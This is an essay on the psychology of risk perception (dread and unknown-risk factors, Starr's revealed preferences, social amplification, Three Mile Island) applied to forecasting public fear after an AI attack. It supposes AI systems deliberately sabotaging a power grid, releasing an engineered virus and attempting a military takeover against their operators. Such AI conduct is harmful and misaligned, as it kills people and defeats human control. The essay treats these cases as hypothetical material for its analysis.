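# Dread risk and public fear of AI after a destructive attack

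## How psychologists measure and map fear of hazards

Risk perception is the study of how dangerous people judge things to be, and why those judgements often differ from accident statistics. Its best-known result is that people's fear of a hazard (an activity, substance or technology that can cause harm) depends only loosely on how many people it kills each year. Fear depends much more on whether those exposed seem unable to control the hazard, whether it could kill thousands at once, and whether it provokes a gut feeling of horror. Psychologists call a hazard that scores high on such questions a dread risk, and nuclear power has been their standard example since the 1970s. An attack carried out by AI systems would seem, at first sight, to be a dread risk too. If it is, half a century of hazard ratings gives some basis for guessing how the public would react.

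In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Three were groups of lay people: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a business and professional group). The fourth consisted of experts. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th, between railroads and food colouring.

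A few lines from the full table, which the same three psychologists reprinted a few years later, give an idea of where the groups agreed and where they did not (1 is the riskiest):

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
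| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

*Rating the Risks* compared experts' and lay people's risk judgements with the best technical estimates of annual deaths that could be found, which covered 25 of the 30 items. The experts' judgements followed those estimates so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. The lay judgements followed them only moderately. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that lay people asked to estimate annual deaths instead of "risk" gave numbers fairly similar to the technical ones, so ignorance of the death figures is a poor explanation for the difference. When asked about risk, lay people also took other things into account, which the research programme set out to identify.

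### Starr's reading of the accident record

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people will accept from a technology in return for its benefits. He proposed to infer this from the risks they already tolerated rather than by asking them, a method called revealed preference. Starr assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at what Slovic and colleagues quote as an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. On that assumption, an analyst can treat current death rates as acceptable.

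Starr estimated the deaths and benefits from several activities, plotted one against the other, and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary hazards. Both curves seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as deadly and still be acceptable. The voluntary curve also lay about three orders of magnitude above the involuntary one. This gap is the only source of the famous claim that people will accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary hazard, such as food preservatives, that brings the same benefit.

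The figure is much less reliable than its fame suggests. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, used a computer to fit curves to Starr's data points. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8, not 3. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed natural hazards, which had no benefit value, arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Without that point, the other three fitted roughly a sixth power.

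The factor of 1,000 cannot be constant if the two curves have such different slopes. If voluntary risk rises as B^1.8 and involuntary risk as B^6, where B is the benefit, then the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is proportional to 1/B^4.2, and doubling the benefit cuts it by a factor of about 18. The curves that Otway and Cohen fitted cross at some level of benefit, where the ratio is 1. They cautioned against putting much faith in their curves either, because with so few points a single one can change the result substantially. For instance, Starr had valued the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another reasonable method gave at most $100.

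Starr had put caveats on his numbers, and Otway and Cohen blamed the people who cited him for omitting those caveats. Their more general objection would have applied even with perfect data. Accident records show the risks people actually ran but not what they believed about those risks at the time, and those beliefs presumably determine whether someone accepts a risk or protests against it. To learn what people believed, researchers had to ask them.

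### Asking people instead

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues collected expressed preferences, whereas Starr had used revealed preferences. Seventy-six people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, filled in a long questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies. The list included alcoholic beverages, bicycles, commercial aviation, handguns, nuclear power, pesticides, swimming, vaccinations and X-rays. This approach, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and the researcher analyses the ratings statistically, became known as the psychometric paradigm.

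The details of the questionnaire are easiest to follow in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the study online and kept the wording as close to the original as possible. The questionnaire began with a warning that this was a "difficult, if not impossible, task", though similar to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, which people also do without having all the facts.

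In the first task, respondents ranked the hazards and then scored them. Some judged only the risks and others only the benefits. Those who judged risks had to consider the risk of dying as a consequence of each activity, including indirect deaths. The risk of electricity, for example, includes the deaths of miners who dig the coal as well as electrocution. In 1978 they sorted index cards in order of risk, gave the least risky item a 10, and scored everything else relative to that, so a 20 meant twice as risky and a 200 meant 20 times as risky.

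Next, participants judged whether each hazard could be riskier, was acceptable as it stood, or was too risky. If they said it could be riskier or was too risky, they also said by what factor. The acceptable level did not have to be zero, only low enough that more safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it. Participants thought the current risk of most activities was unacceptably high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society has already found the right balance. However, Slovic and colleagues report that studies of this kind do seem to support his claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they consider highly beneficial.

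In the third task, respondents rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales, each measuring a quality that might make a risk more or less frightening.

| Scale | What the respondent judges | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Do people take on the risk by choice? | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | Does death or injury come at once, or later? | immediate | delayed |
| Knowledge of those exposed | How precisely do they know the risks? | known precisely | not known |
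| Scientific knowledge | How precisely does science know the risks? | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Can personal skill or diligence avert death or serious injury? | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | Are the risks novel or familiar? | new | old |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Does it kill people one at a time, or in large numbers at once? | chronic | catastrophic |
| Common or dread | Have people learned to live with it calmly, or do they dread it at a gut level? | common | dread |
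| Severity | If something goes wrong, how likely is it to be fatal? | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

Each person rated 30 hazards on nine scales, for a total of 270 ratings. The researchers then averaged the ratings across people and analyzed only the averages, so each hazard, from bicycles to nuclear power, was represented by nine mean scores. Averaging reduces the effect of careless answers and of people who never use the ends of a scale. It also removes the differences between respondents, so a pattern that holds across hazards may not hold across people, a limitation that critics of the method have emphasized.

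Psychologists then use the averages to see which qualities go with high perceived risk, usually by calculating a correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Slovic and colleagues report correlations for 95 lay people from the same three groups that had ranked nuclear power. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated at 0.71 with severity (how likely a mishap is to kill), 0.68 with dread and 0.30 with catastrophic potential. Its correlations with voluntariness (−0.05), control (−0.07) and familiarity (0.05) were close to zero.

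The result for voluntariness also seems to count against Starr, but only indirectly. His claim was about which risks people accept for a given benefit, while the correlation concerns how big people think the risks are. Someone may judge mountain climbing to be very risky and still see no reason to stop anybody from doing it. Later questionnaire studies did find that voluntariness was not the only influence on acceptance. Control, familiarity, fairness, catastrophic potential and the state of knowledge also seemed to matter.

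### How nine scales become two

Those qualities are hard to separate because when people rate a hazard as voluntary, they also tend to rate it as controllable and well understood. If several scales always move together, they are to some extent measuring the same thing, and it would be simpler to name that thing and give it a single score. Factor analysis is the statistical technique for doing this.

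Suppose, for example, that people rate four hazards on four scales, with the average ratings shown below. The numbers are invented, and a higher score is more alarming on every scale. In the real questionnaire, the control and newness scales run the other way.

| Hazard | Uncontrollable | Catastrophic | Dread | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Microwave ovens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
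| Large dams | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Nuclear reactors | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Bicycles and microwave ovens score low in each of the first three columns, while dams and reactors score high in each. The correlations are 0.93 between "uncontrollable" and "catastrophic", 0.82 between "uncontrollable" and "dread", and 0.97 between "catastrophic" and "dread". Because a hazard's score in one of these columns is a decent guide to its scores in the other two, little is lost by replacing all three with a single factor, their average. That average is 1.7 for bicycles, 2.3 for microwave ovens, 5.7 for dams and 6.3 for reactors.

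Newness, the fourth column, needs a separate score because it is only weakly correlated with one pair of columns and not at all with the third. Its correlation is exactly zero with "uncontrollable" and only 0.20 and 0.24 with the other two, because one of the harmless items is new and so is one of the frightening ones.

A plain average gives every scale the same weight. Principal components analysis, the version of the technique that the psychologists used, finds the weighted combination of scales that captures as much of the variation among the hazards as possible, then a second combination that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. In this example, the first component accounts for 71 percent of the variation. It correlates at 0.93 or higher with each of the first three scales but at only 0.23 with newness. The second component accounts for another 25 percent and is almost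 entirely newness, with which it correlates at 0.97. Two numbers per hazard therefore preserve 96 percent of the variation in the four scales. The last step, varimax rotation, turns the axes so that each scale lines up as closely as possible with one of them, which makes the axes easier to name.

*Rating the Risks* reported a similar result with 30 real hazards and nine real scales, though the calculations are longer and the fit is less neat. The nine scales reduced to two factors, which were apparently the same in all four groups of respondents.

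The psychologists named the factors dread risk and unknown risk, based on their interpretation of which scales correlated. Respondents did not rate dread risk directly. The term is easy to confuse with the scale for gut-level dread, which is only one of the scales that make up the factor.

Despite the disagreement between the public and the experts, all four groups gave nuclear power quite similar mean ratings on the nine scales. On average, those ratings put it at or near the extreme for every undesirable quality. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, and ordinary electric power as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded.

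The groups differed in how these qualities related to their judgements of risk. Dread, lethality, and their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one together predicted the League members' and students' judgements almost perfectly. The experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine scales. An expert could agree that nuclear power was dreaded, new and potentially catastrophic, and still rank it 20th, because those qualities didn't change the number of people it killed per year.

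### What people expected of a disastrous year

Respondents estimated how many deaths each hazard causes in an average year and gave a "disaster multiplier", the factor by which the toll would grow if the coming year were unusually bad. Multiplying the two gives the number of deaths a person expects in a disastrous year, which is a measure of how large a disaster they fear.

For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents estimated more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25 percent estimated 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* compares these figures with the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment. The study estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and at the worst population density, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, it put the odds against such an accident in the coming year at about 2,000,000 to 1.

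The comparison is a little unfair to the public. The official figure counts only prompt deaths, and respondents may well have been thinking of cancers that appear years later. Respondents were also asked how bad a disaster would be if it came, so a person who answered 100,000 was not claiming that such a year was likely. A good part of the sample pictured something on the scale of a war. The researchers thought this image of disaster could explain much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its actual deaths. They did not think it explained the ratings in general, because most of the 30 items, such as power mowers and skiing, have few or no disastrous years.

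The same issue would be more acute with an AI attack, because there is no actuarial record of such attacks and people would have to base the toll they imagine on something other than experience.

### The map of 81 hazards

The two factors could have resulted from the particular choice of 30 hazards and nine scales. The same group of psychologists therefore repeated the study with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, and again found two main factors. Several studies also found a third, which reflects how many people are exposed to the hazard. Because each hazard has a score on both main factors, researchers can plot it as a point on a map called the factor space, with dread risk on the horizontal axis and unknown risk on the vertical.

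Eleven of the characteristics mark the dread axis. At its high end, people see a hazard as uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, a global threat, fatal, unfair in how it spreads its risks and benefits, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, getting worse, involuntary, and likely to affect them personally. Hazards at the low end are seen as the opposite. Five more characteristics mark the unknown axis. At its high end, people see the harm as unobservable, unknown to those exposed, delayed, new, and not understood by science.

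The two factors shifted slightly between studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that involuntariness was associated with the unknown factor in the 1978 results but with dread on the larger map. This is a reason to treat the factors as useful summaries of a particular set of ratings rather than fixed features of the mind. Changing the hazards seems to have had less effect. The structure stayed much the same when the researchers split nuclear power into narrower hazards such as waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents.

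The upper right corner of the map holds the hazards that people both dread and find mysterious, including nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste, fallout from nuclear weapons, DNA technology and satellite crashes. The lower right holds threats that people dread but feel they understand, such as nerve gas accidents, large dams, coal mining accidents and commercial aviation. The upper left holds hazards that seem unfamiliar but not frightening, including microwave ovens, oral contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics and saccharin. Bicycles, power mowers, trampolines and recreational boating are in the lower left, where the risks are familiar and cause little dread. Car accidents are also low on the unknown axis, although the experts had ranked motor vehicles as the riskiest of the 30 items.

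Some of these positions look dated. The map shows how particular groups of Americans saw these hazards around 1980, and people today might well rate microwave ovens much like toasters. A new technology can move down the map as people get used to it, and an accident can presumably move one to the right.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) presented this kind of research as a basis for understanding and anticipating public responses to hazards. The politically relevant claim is that the further right a hazard lies on the map, the more strictly people want the government to regulate it. Applying this claim to AI requires specifying what would be plotted on the map.

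### Hazards and attacks

A destructive AI attack is an event in which AI systems, acting without authorisation, deliberately cause deaths or large-scale damage. The definition includes a failed attempt to seize control. It excludes a crash caused by a faulty driverless car, because the harm is not deliberate, and a terrorist's use of an AI model as a tool, because the person intends the harm and the system follows instructions.

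AI is not among the 30 hazards or the 81, as expected given the dates of the lists. The larger problem is that people rated hazards, whereas an attack is a single event. Someone who rates "nuclear power" gives one number for everything the term brings to mind, including plants that run without trouble, waste, the bomb and possible accidents. An attack has a date, a death toll, a known or disputed cause, and pictures on the news. The second list includes some entries that are closer to events, such as "railroad collisions", "nuclear reactor accidents" and "auto accidents", but these are still types of accident rather than particular ones.

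Slovic and colleagues noted that railroad accidents differ in type (collision, derailment, fire), cause (operator error, mechanical failure, a mudslide) and consequence. They left open whether the same map would appear if people rated many different accidents of one kind, such as railroad accidents. They also studied single accidents by asking how far each would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones, which they called signal potential. A hazard's position on the map is not enough on its own to predict how people will react to a single event, and AI's position may change after an attack.

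None of the nine scales, and none of those that define the two axes of the larger map, measures whether anyone meant to cause the harm. This omission mattered little for dams, X-rays and food colouring, where the question would make no sense, but intent is one of the main considerations in an attack.

A study from the same period suggests that people do sort threats by intention when they are free to. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to judge how similar 18 causes of death were, without giving them any scales to use. Slovic and colleagues report that people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though its profile on the usual risk characteristics was very different from theirs. Nuclear accidents fell into a separate cluster of technological disasters, along with toxic chemical spills. A destructive AI attack could fit both clusters, since it would be both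 a technology out of control and an act of violence. Whether nuclear power or terrorism was the better precedent for the public's reaction would depend on whether people saw the attack mainly as a technological disaster or mainly as violence.

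## The case that an AI attack would be an extreme dread risk

People who expect an extreme reaction think an AI attack would combine the worst features of a nuclear accident and terrorism. Most people could neither understand nor control the technology, as with a nuclear reactor, and the harm would be deliberate, as in a terrorist bombing. Those who expect an extreme reaction also think that people's ratings of a risk can predict their political demands, so if the public rated the attack at the far end of the dread axis, it would demand strict regulation, even if few people had died.

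### How people would probably rate an attack

Control is the easiest quality to score. Drivers can slow down and climbers can check their ropes, and the 75 Americans Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed in 2013 rated both activities fairly controllable. They gave nuclear power 2.19 out of 7, the lowest control score of the 30 hazards. Someone at home during a cyberattack on the power grid, or in the path of an engineered virus, could do about as little as someone downwind of a reactor. Experts might not be able to do much either, because the AI systems would be acting against the wishes of the people who run them, while a failing reactor doesn't resist operators' attempts to shut it down.

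Exposure to an attack would also be involuntary. Many victims might use AI every day, but people who ask a chatbot to write an email haven't agreed to the risk that AI systems will attack a power station. The case also looks strong on fairness, one of the qualities behind the larger map, because much of the profit from AI goes to a few companies and their investors, while an attack could kill people who had never used their products. Respondents would probably also say that the risk is growing, since developers release more capable models every few months. "Dangerous to future generations" fits a takeover attempt, which might be irreversible if it succeeded, much better than it fits a blackout.

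Catastrophic potential depends more on the attack. Still, people rate nuclear power as highly catastrophic even though most reactors never hurt anyone, so they seem to judge nuclear power partly by the worst accident they can imagine. If they judged AI the same way, they would probably rate it as highly catastrophic too, because thousands of copies of one model can run at once, and a fault in one copy is presumably a fault in all of them.

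Gut dread is harder to guess because it seems to depend on what people associate with a hazard as well as on its properties. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggested that people may dread reactors but not X-rays because nuclear power began with the bomb. Opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes.

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but decades of films have shown machines turning on their makers. Slovic and colleagues thought that films such as *Jaws* or *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear plant, could seriously distort people's judgements of risk. They attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something likely if examples of it come easily to mind. At present many people can picture a hostile AI but presumably think of it as science fiction, whereas after an attack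 they would have seen a real example on the news.

An attack would probably also score high on the unknown axis. The hazard is new, most people exposed to it would have little idea how the systems worked, and researchers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. The main exception is delay, since a blackout does its damage at once. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. People might therefore see an AI attack more as they saw nuclear power in the 1970s than as they see it now.

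### Three attacks beside nuclear power

How extreme the scores would be depends on what the AI systems did. Consider three invented cases:

- **Grid attack.** AI systems shut down part of a country's power grid for three days. A dozen people die, mostly because medical equipment fails.
- **Pathogen.** AI systems get a laboratory to make an engineered virus and then release it. It kills tens of thousands of people over several months.
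- **Failed takeover.** AI systems try to seize a country's military and communications networks. Five thousand people die in two days before engineers shut the systems down.

The table gives each case's scores on the nine 1978 scales. The figures for nuclear power and the average hazard are means from the 2013 survey. The scores in the three AI columns are the author's illustration, not survey data. Each row label describes a score of 7, so for "controllable" and "old", low scores are more alarming.

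| A score of 7 means | Nuclear power | Average of 30 hazards | Grid attack | Pathogen | Failed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 2.85 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 3.59 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Not known to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.99 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Not known to science | 2.47 | 2.40 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.32 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Old | 3.73 | 5.33 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 3.19 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
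| Dread | 5.28 | 2.84 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.16 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The three attacks differ most in immediacy, catastrophic potential, severity and gut-level dread. The grid attack scores low on severity because nearly everyone survives a blackout, and only moderately on dread because storms also cause blackouts and people have learned to live with them. The attacks hardly differ in voluntariness, newness or how well those exposed know the risk, because AI systems carried out all three. The pathogen attack and the failed takeover differ clearly only in immediacy.

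A rough dread score is the average of the five scales that grouped together as dread risk in 2013: voluntariness, control (reversed), catastrophic potential, gut-level dread and severity. Nuclear power scores 5.6, commercial aviation 4.9, railroads 4.0 and the average hazard 3.3. The failed takeover scores 6.8 and the pathogen 6.4, both well above nuclear power. The grid attack scores 4.0, the same as railroads.

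These numbers are biased in favour of the argument. Each AI score is one person's guess, while the nuclear figures average the ratings of people who disagreed, and such averages are rarely close to the end of a scale. In 2013, no hazard averaged more than 6.00 for catastrophic potential, though nuclear power's mean had been 0.46 higher in 1978 than it was in 2013. If every AI score on the five dread scales were one point less alarming, the takeover would average 5.8, still just ahead of nuclear power. The pathogen would average 5.4, slightly behind nuclear power, and the grid attack would average 3.0, below the average hazard. The table also compares disasters with a technology, and "Chernobyl" would presumably have scored higher than "nuclear power".

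An AI attack that killed thousands would plausibly be an extreme dread risk, but the ratings alone don't support that claim for an attack like the one on the grid.

### From dread to regulation

Slovic based his claim about dread and regulation on the map of 81 hazards. People thought the hazards further to the right, the more dreaded ones, were riskier, and they wanted those risks reduced more and regulated more strictly. Position on the unknown axis mattered much less. If the same pattern held for AI, an attack that moved AI to the right edge of the map would bring demands for regulation as strict as those for any other technology on it.

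The 1978 study supports part of this. Fischhoff and colleagues told respondents that an unacceptable risk called for serious action, such as legislation, and asked how many times safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable. Across the 30 hazards, respondents wanted larger reductions in risks they thought were greater. The correlation was 0.66 among respondents who had first judged risks and 0.75 among those who had first judged benefits.

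Fox-Glassman and Weber asked the same question 35 years later and found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet the average respondent considered that risk about acceptable at its current level. Dread was still associated with higher perceived risk in 2013, but it did not significantly predict how much risk people would accept.

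This is a serious problem for the argument, though some of the 2013 answers are questionable. The respondents who had first judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, and they thought commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier than it was. It is hard to believe that Americans wanted tougher laws on skiing than on nuclear power. That group had only 33 people, and the task was so tiring that the researchers spread it over five pages so people could take breaks. The question may not measure the wish for regulation very well, but then the stronger correlations from 1978 are less convincing too.

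Even if the correlation is sound, it compares different hazards at one time, so it doesn't show how demand for regulation changes when people come to dread one hazard more. People dread nuclear power more than bicycles and want stricter rules for it, but this doesn't mean that they would want correspondingly stricter rules for AI if an attack made them dread it more. That prediction needs evidence of how attitudes changed after actual events.

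### Why a small attack might matter

The best evidence about events comes from Slovic's work on signal potential, which is how far people take an accident as a warning. He asked people to judge the signal potential of accidents involving 30 of the hazards on the map. They gave the highest ratings to accidents involving hazards in the upper right corner, which are both dreaded and unfamiliar.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, argue that the public response to an accident depends less on the death toll than on what people learn from it about future accidents. A train wreck can kill many people but cause little social disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. But a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm the whole country if people conclude that nobody understands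 or controls the system.

Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died at the time, and Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation it released. The accident still devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulators imposed stricter rules, reactors around the world operated less, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. Slovic cited an estimate that the accident cost the industry and society a total of $500 billion.

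That figure came from a single source, and the accident probably wasn't responsible for the full amount. *Facts vs. Fears*, published a year after the accident, describes an industry that was already unpopular. Opponents had been delaying the licensing and construction of American plants for some time, at great cost. Three Mile Island gave an existing movement its best argument, and nobody can say exactly how much of the later damage would have happened without it. But even a tenth of the estimate would be $50 billion, and the accident caused no immediate deaths.

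Of the three invented attacks, the one on the grid is most like Three Mile Island. Its dread score was no higher than that of railroads, but people who heard about it would ask what the same AI systems could do next time, rather than how dangerous blackouts are. This is probably the strongest part of the case for an extreme reaction, because it applies even to attacks that kill very few people.

AI attacks might be a stronger warning of further harm than reactor accidents are. A reactor accident suggests that other reactors of the same design have the same weakness, but reactors do not cause accidents on purpose. People who believed that AI systems had attacked deliberately would have reason to expect another attempt, perhaps one designed to get around whatever stopped the first.

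People can interpret the same warning differently, though. Slovic and colleagues observed that some people took Three Mile Island as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible. Others saw that the safety systems had held and became more confident in them. People could interpret a failed takeover in either way. Developers could say, perhaps truthfully, that engineers had shut the systems down and that the safeguards had worked in the end. Some people might find this reassuring after the grid attack, but few would if 5,000 people had died.

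### How the effects would spread

Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain how an accident like Three Mile Island can have effects far out of proportion to its damage. They called the process the social amplification of risk and borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which each transmitter between a source and a receiver strengthens some signals and weakens others. For risks, the transmitters, which they called "stations," include scientists, government agencies, the news media, activist groups, and people's friends and colleagues.

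The first stage is the flow of information. Hardly anyone experiences a reactor accident directly, so most people react to what they hear about it. Four features of that information can amplify the risk.

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage draws attention away from other problems and reminds people of earlier failures, even when the coverage is accurate and balanced.
- **Dispute.** When experts disagree in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
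- **Dramatisation.** During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.
- **Symbols.** Nuclear energy brings mushroom clouds to mind, whereas solar power suggests warmth and comfort.

An AI attack would probably have all four. Dispute seems especially likely. Investigators can inspect the valves after a reactor accident, but after an AI attack, developers, independent researchers and governments would have to work out whether the systems had intended the harm, malfunctioned or followed someone's instructions, and they might argue about it for months.

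Attempts to reassure people could frighten them more. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by going through all the ways radioactive material might escape and showing that each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking that they had never realised so many things could go wrong. An AI company that published a careful list of attacks its safeguards would prevent could alarm people in the same way.

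In the second stage, people interpret the information and act on it. They use mental shortcuts such as availability, take cues from the groups they belong to, and draw conclusions about the people in charge from the event. Kasperson and colleagues list several kinds of news that may have high signal value. If officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the managers are hiding the danger. People can also come to stigmatize a technology or place and avoid it.

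These reactions have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, higher insurance costs, protests and new regulation, and people react to those in turn. The effects can reach companies that had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25 percent. After an AI attack, developers whose systems had taken no part in it might likewise lose customers.

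The reaction to a disaster can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators worldwide shut down their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. A government that ordered all AI systems off overnight might do similar harm if hospitals or grid operators depended on those systems.

The amplification framework convincingly describes how a small event becomes a large one, but it is much weaker as a forecast. It also covers attenuation, in which serious risks get little public attention, and Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. The framework would therefore explain either panic or indifference after an AI attack. They admitted that they had only a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left it to future research to show whether a full theory could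 predict public responses. The case for expecting amplification with AI has to rely on the ratings and the precedent of Three Mile Island.

### When the harm is deliberate

Because the rating scales leave out intent, they may understate the fear of an AI attack. Newspaper coverage provides some indirect evidence. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a count of the deaths reported over a year in two American newspapers on opposite coasts. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents and almost 100 times as many as homicide. Yet accidents got more than three times as many articles as disease, and homicide got about three times as many. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long as those on disease. Per death, accidents got roughly 50 times as many articles as disease, and homicide roughly 300 times as many.

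Accidents and homicides are both sudden and dramatic, so the remaining sixfold difference between them may partly reflect an interest in intentional harm. It may also reflect how newspapers cover crime, since trials produce articles long after the death. Readers' beliefs matched the coverage. In a related study, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed around 11 times as many people. It is unclear whether the newspapers misled their readers or gave them what they wanted.

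Experiments can isolate the effect of intent by keeping the harm the same. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske did this in a series of experiments reported in their 2013 paper, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. In one, participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Those who read that he had done it on purpose thought the employees had suffered more, although the loss was identical. The effect also appeared when participants estimated damage in money, and when they had an incentive to be accurate. Ames and Fiske traced the effect to the wish to blame someone.

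If this carries over to AI, people would judge a deliberate blackout to be worse than an accidental one of the same length. But the experiments involved fairly small harms and human culprits. It isn't obvious that people would react the same way to a machine.

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how people judge machines that kill, although these deaths are not intentional. In a survey of 499 people published in 2019, Peng Liu and two colleagues asked some respondents whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving vehicles, and asked others the same about vehicles with human drivers. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally.

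By contrast, participants in a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues blamed a machine less than a human when both had made mistakes. The study presented hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether it was the human or the machine. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty AI in cars.

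The two results are compatible, because people may demand a higher standard of safety from a machine beforehand and still hesitate to blame it afterwards. After an AI attack, that hesitation might not reduce the reaction by much, because people could blame the company that built the AI systems instead. But it would make the attack seem more like an industrial disaster and less like terrorism. How much intent adds to the fear would depend on whether the public believed the systems had meant to do harm, and experts would disagree about whether they had.

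### The forecast about DNA technology

The psychologists have used their map to make this kind of prediction before. In 1987 Slovic pointed out that people saw DNA technology in much the same way as nuclear power, and he suggested that it could face some of the same opposition after an accident. In both his case and that of AI, the technology lies in the upper right corner of the map, nothing terrible has happened yet, and the map supposedly shows what the public will do when something does.

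Slovic's forecast was about the aftermath of an accident. The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog, names no accident but counted the forecast as a success because many people had come to fear that genetically modified crops cause cancer and birth defects. Opposition to the crops is evidence that people were uneasy about the technology, but it doesn't test the forecast.

The unease was foreseeable in 1987. *Facts vs. Fears* had already described the reaction of the 1970s, when scientists publicly raised the possibility that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories. At first the scientists won praise for their sense of responsibility. Then, although nobody had been hurt, the scenarios became more frightening, the most frightening ones got the most publicity, and critics turned on the scientists.

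The closest real test was probably the death in 1999 of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration halted the university's gene therapy trials, but no movement comparable to the anti-nuclear movement followed. This is also a weak test, because one death in a medical trial is a much smaller event than the laboratory accidents people had feared, and Gelsinger had agreed to take part.

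The map identified a technology that would cause controversy, but it was less useful for predicting which uses people would oppose. Insulin made by genetically modified bacteria drew little protest, while food made from modified crops drew a great deal, although both would come under "DNA technology" on a questionnaire. "AI" is at least as broad a label, and an attack might turn people against some uses of it while they kept the ones they liked.

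## The case that benefits and familiarity would limit the fear

Those who expect a milder reaction point to the uses of AI that people like. People don't operate nuclear reactors in their daily lives, but many use a chatbot every day to draft a letter or ask about a rash. They use it by choice, can stop, and presumably continue because it helps. By the time of an attack, they would have had years of experience with AI that mostly did what they wanted.

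The car is probably the best precedent. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and people are well aware of the danger. The League of Women Voters members ranked motor vehicles second in riskiness, after nuclear power. Yet there is no large movement to abolish cars, because most people would find life very difficult without one. If people relied on AI that much, even a deadly attack might lead to inspections and better safeguards rather than a campaign against the technology. Starr also claimed that people accept more risk from activities they choose and benefit from, although later evidence supports the part about benefits better than the part about choice.

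### Two kinds of radiation

X-ray machines and nuclear reactors both expose people to radiation, which nobody can see or feel and which can cause cancer years later. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first and X-rays well down the list, so radiation alone doesn't explain why they feared nuclear power more. The experts ranked X-rays as the riskier of the two.

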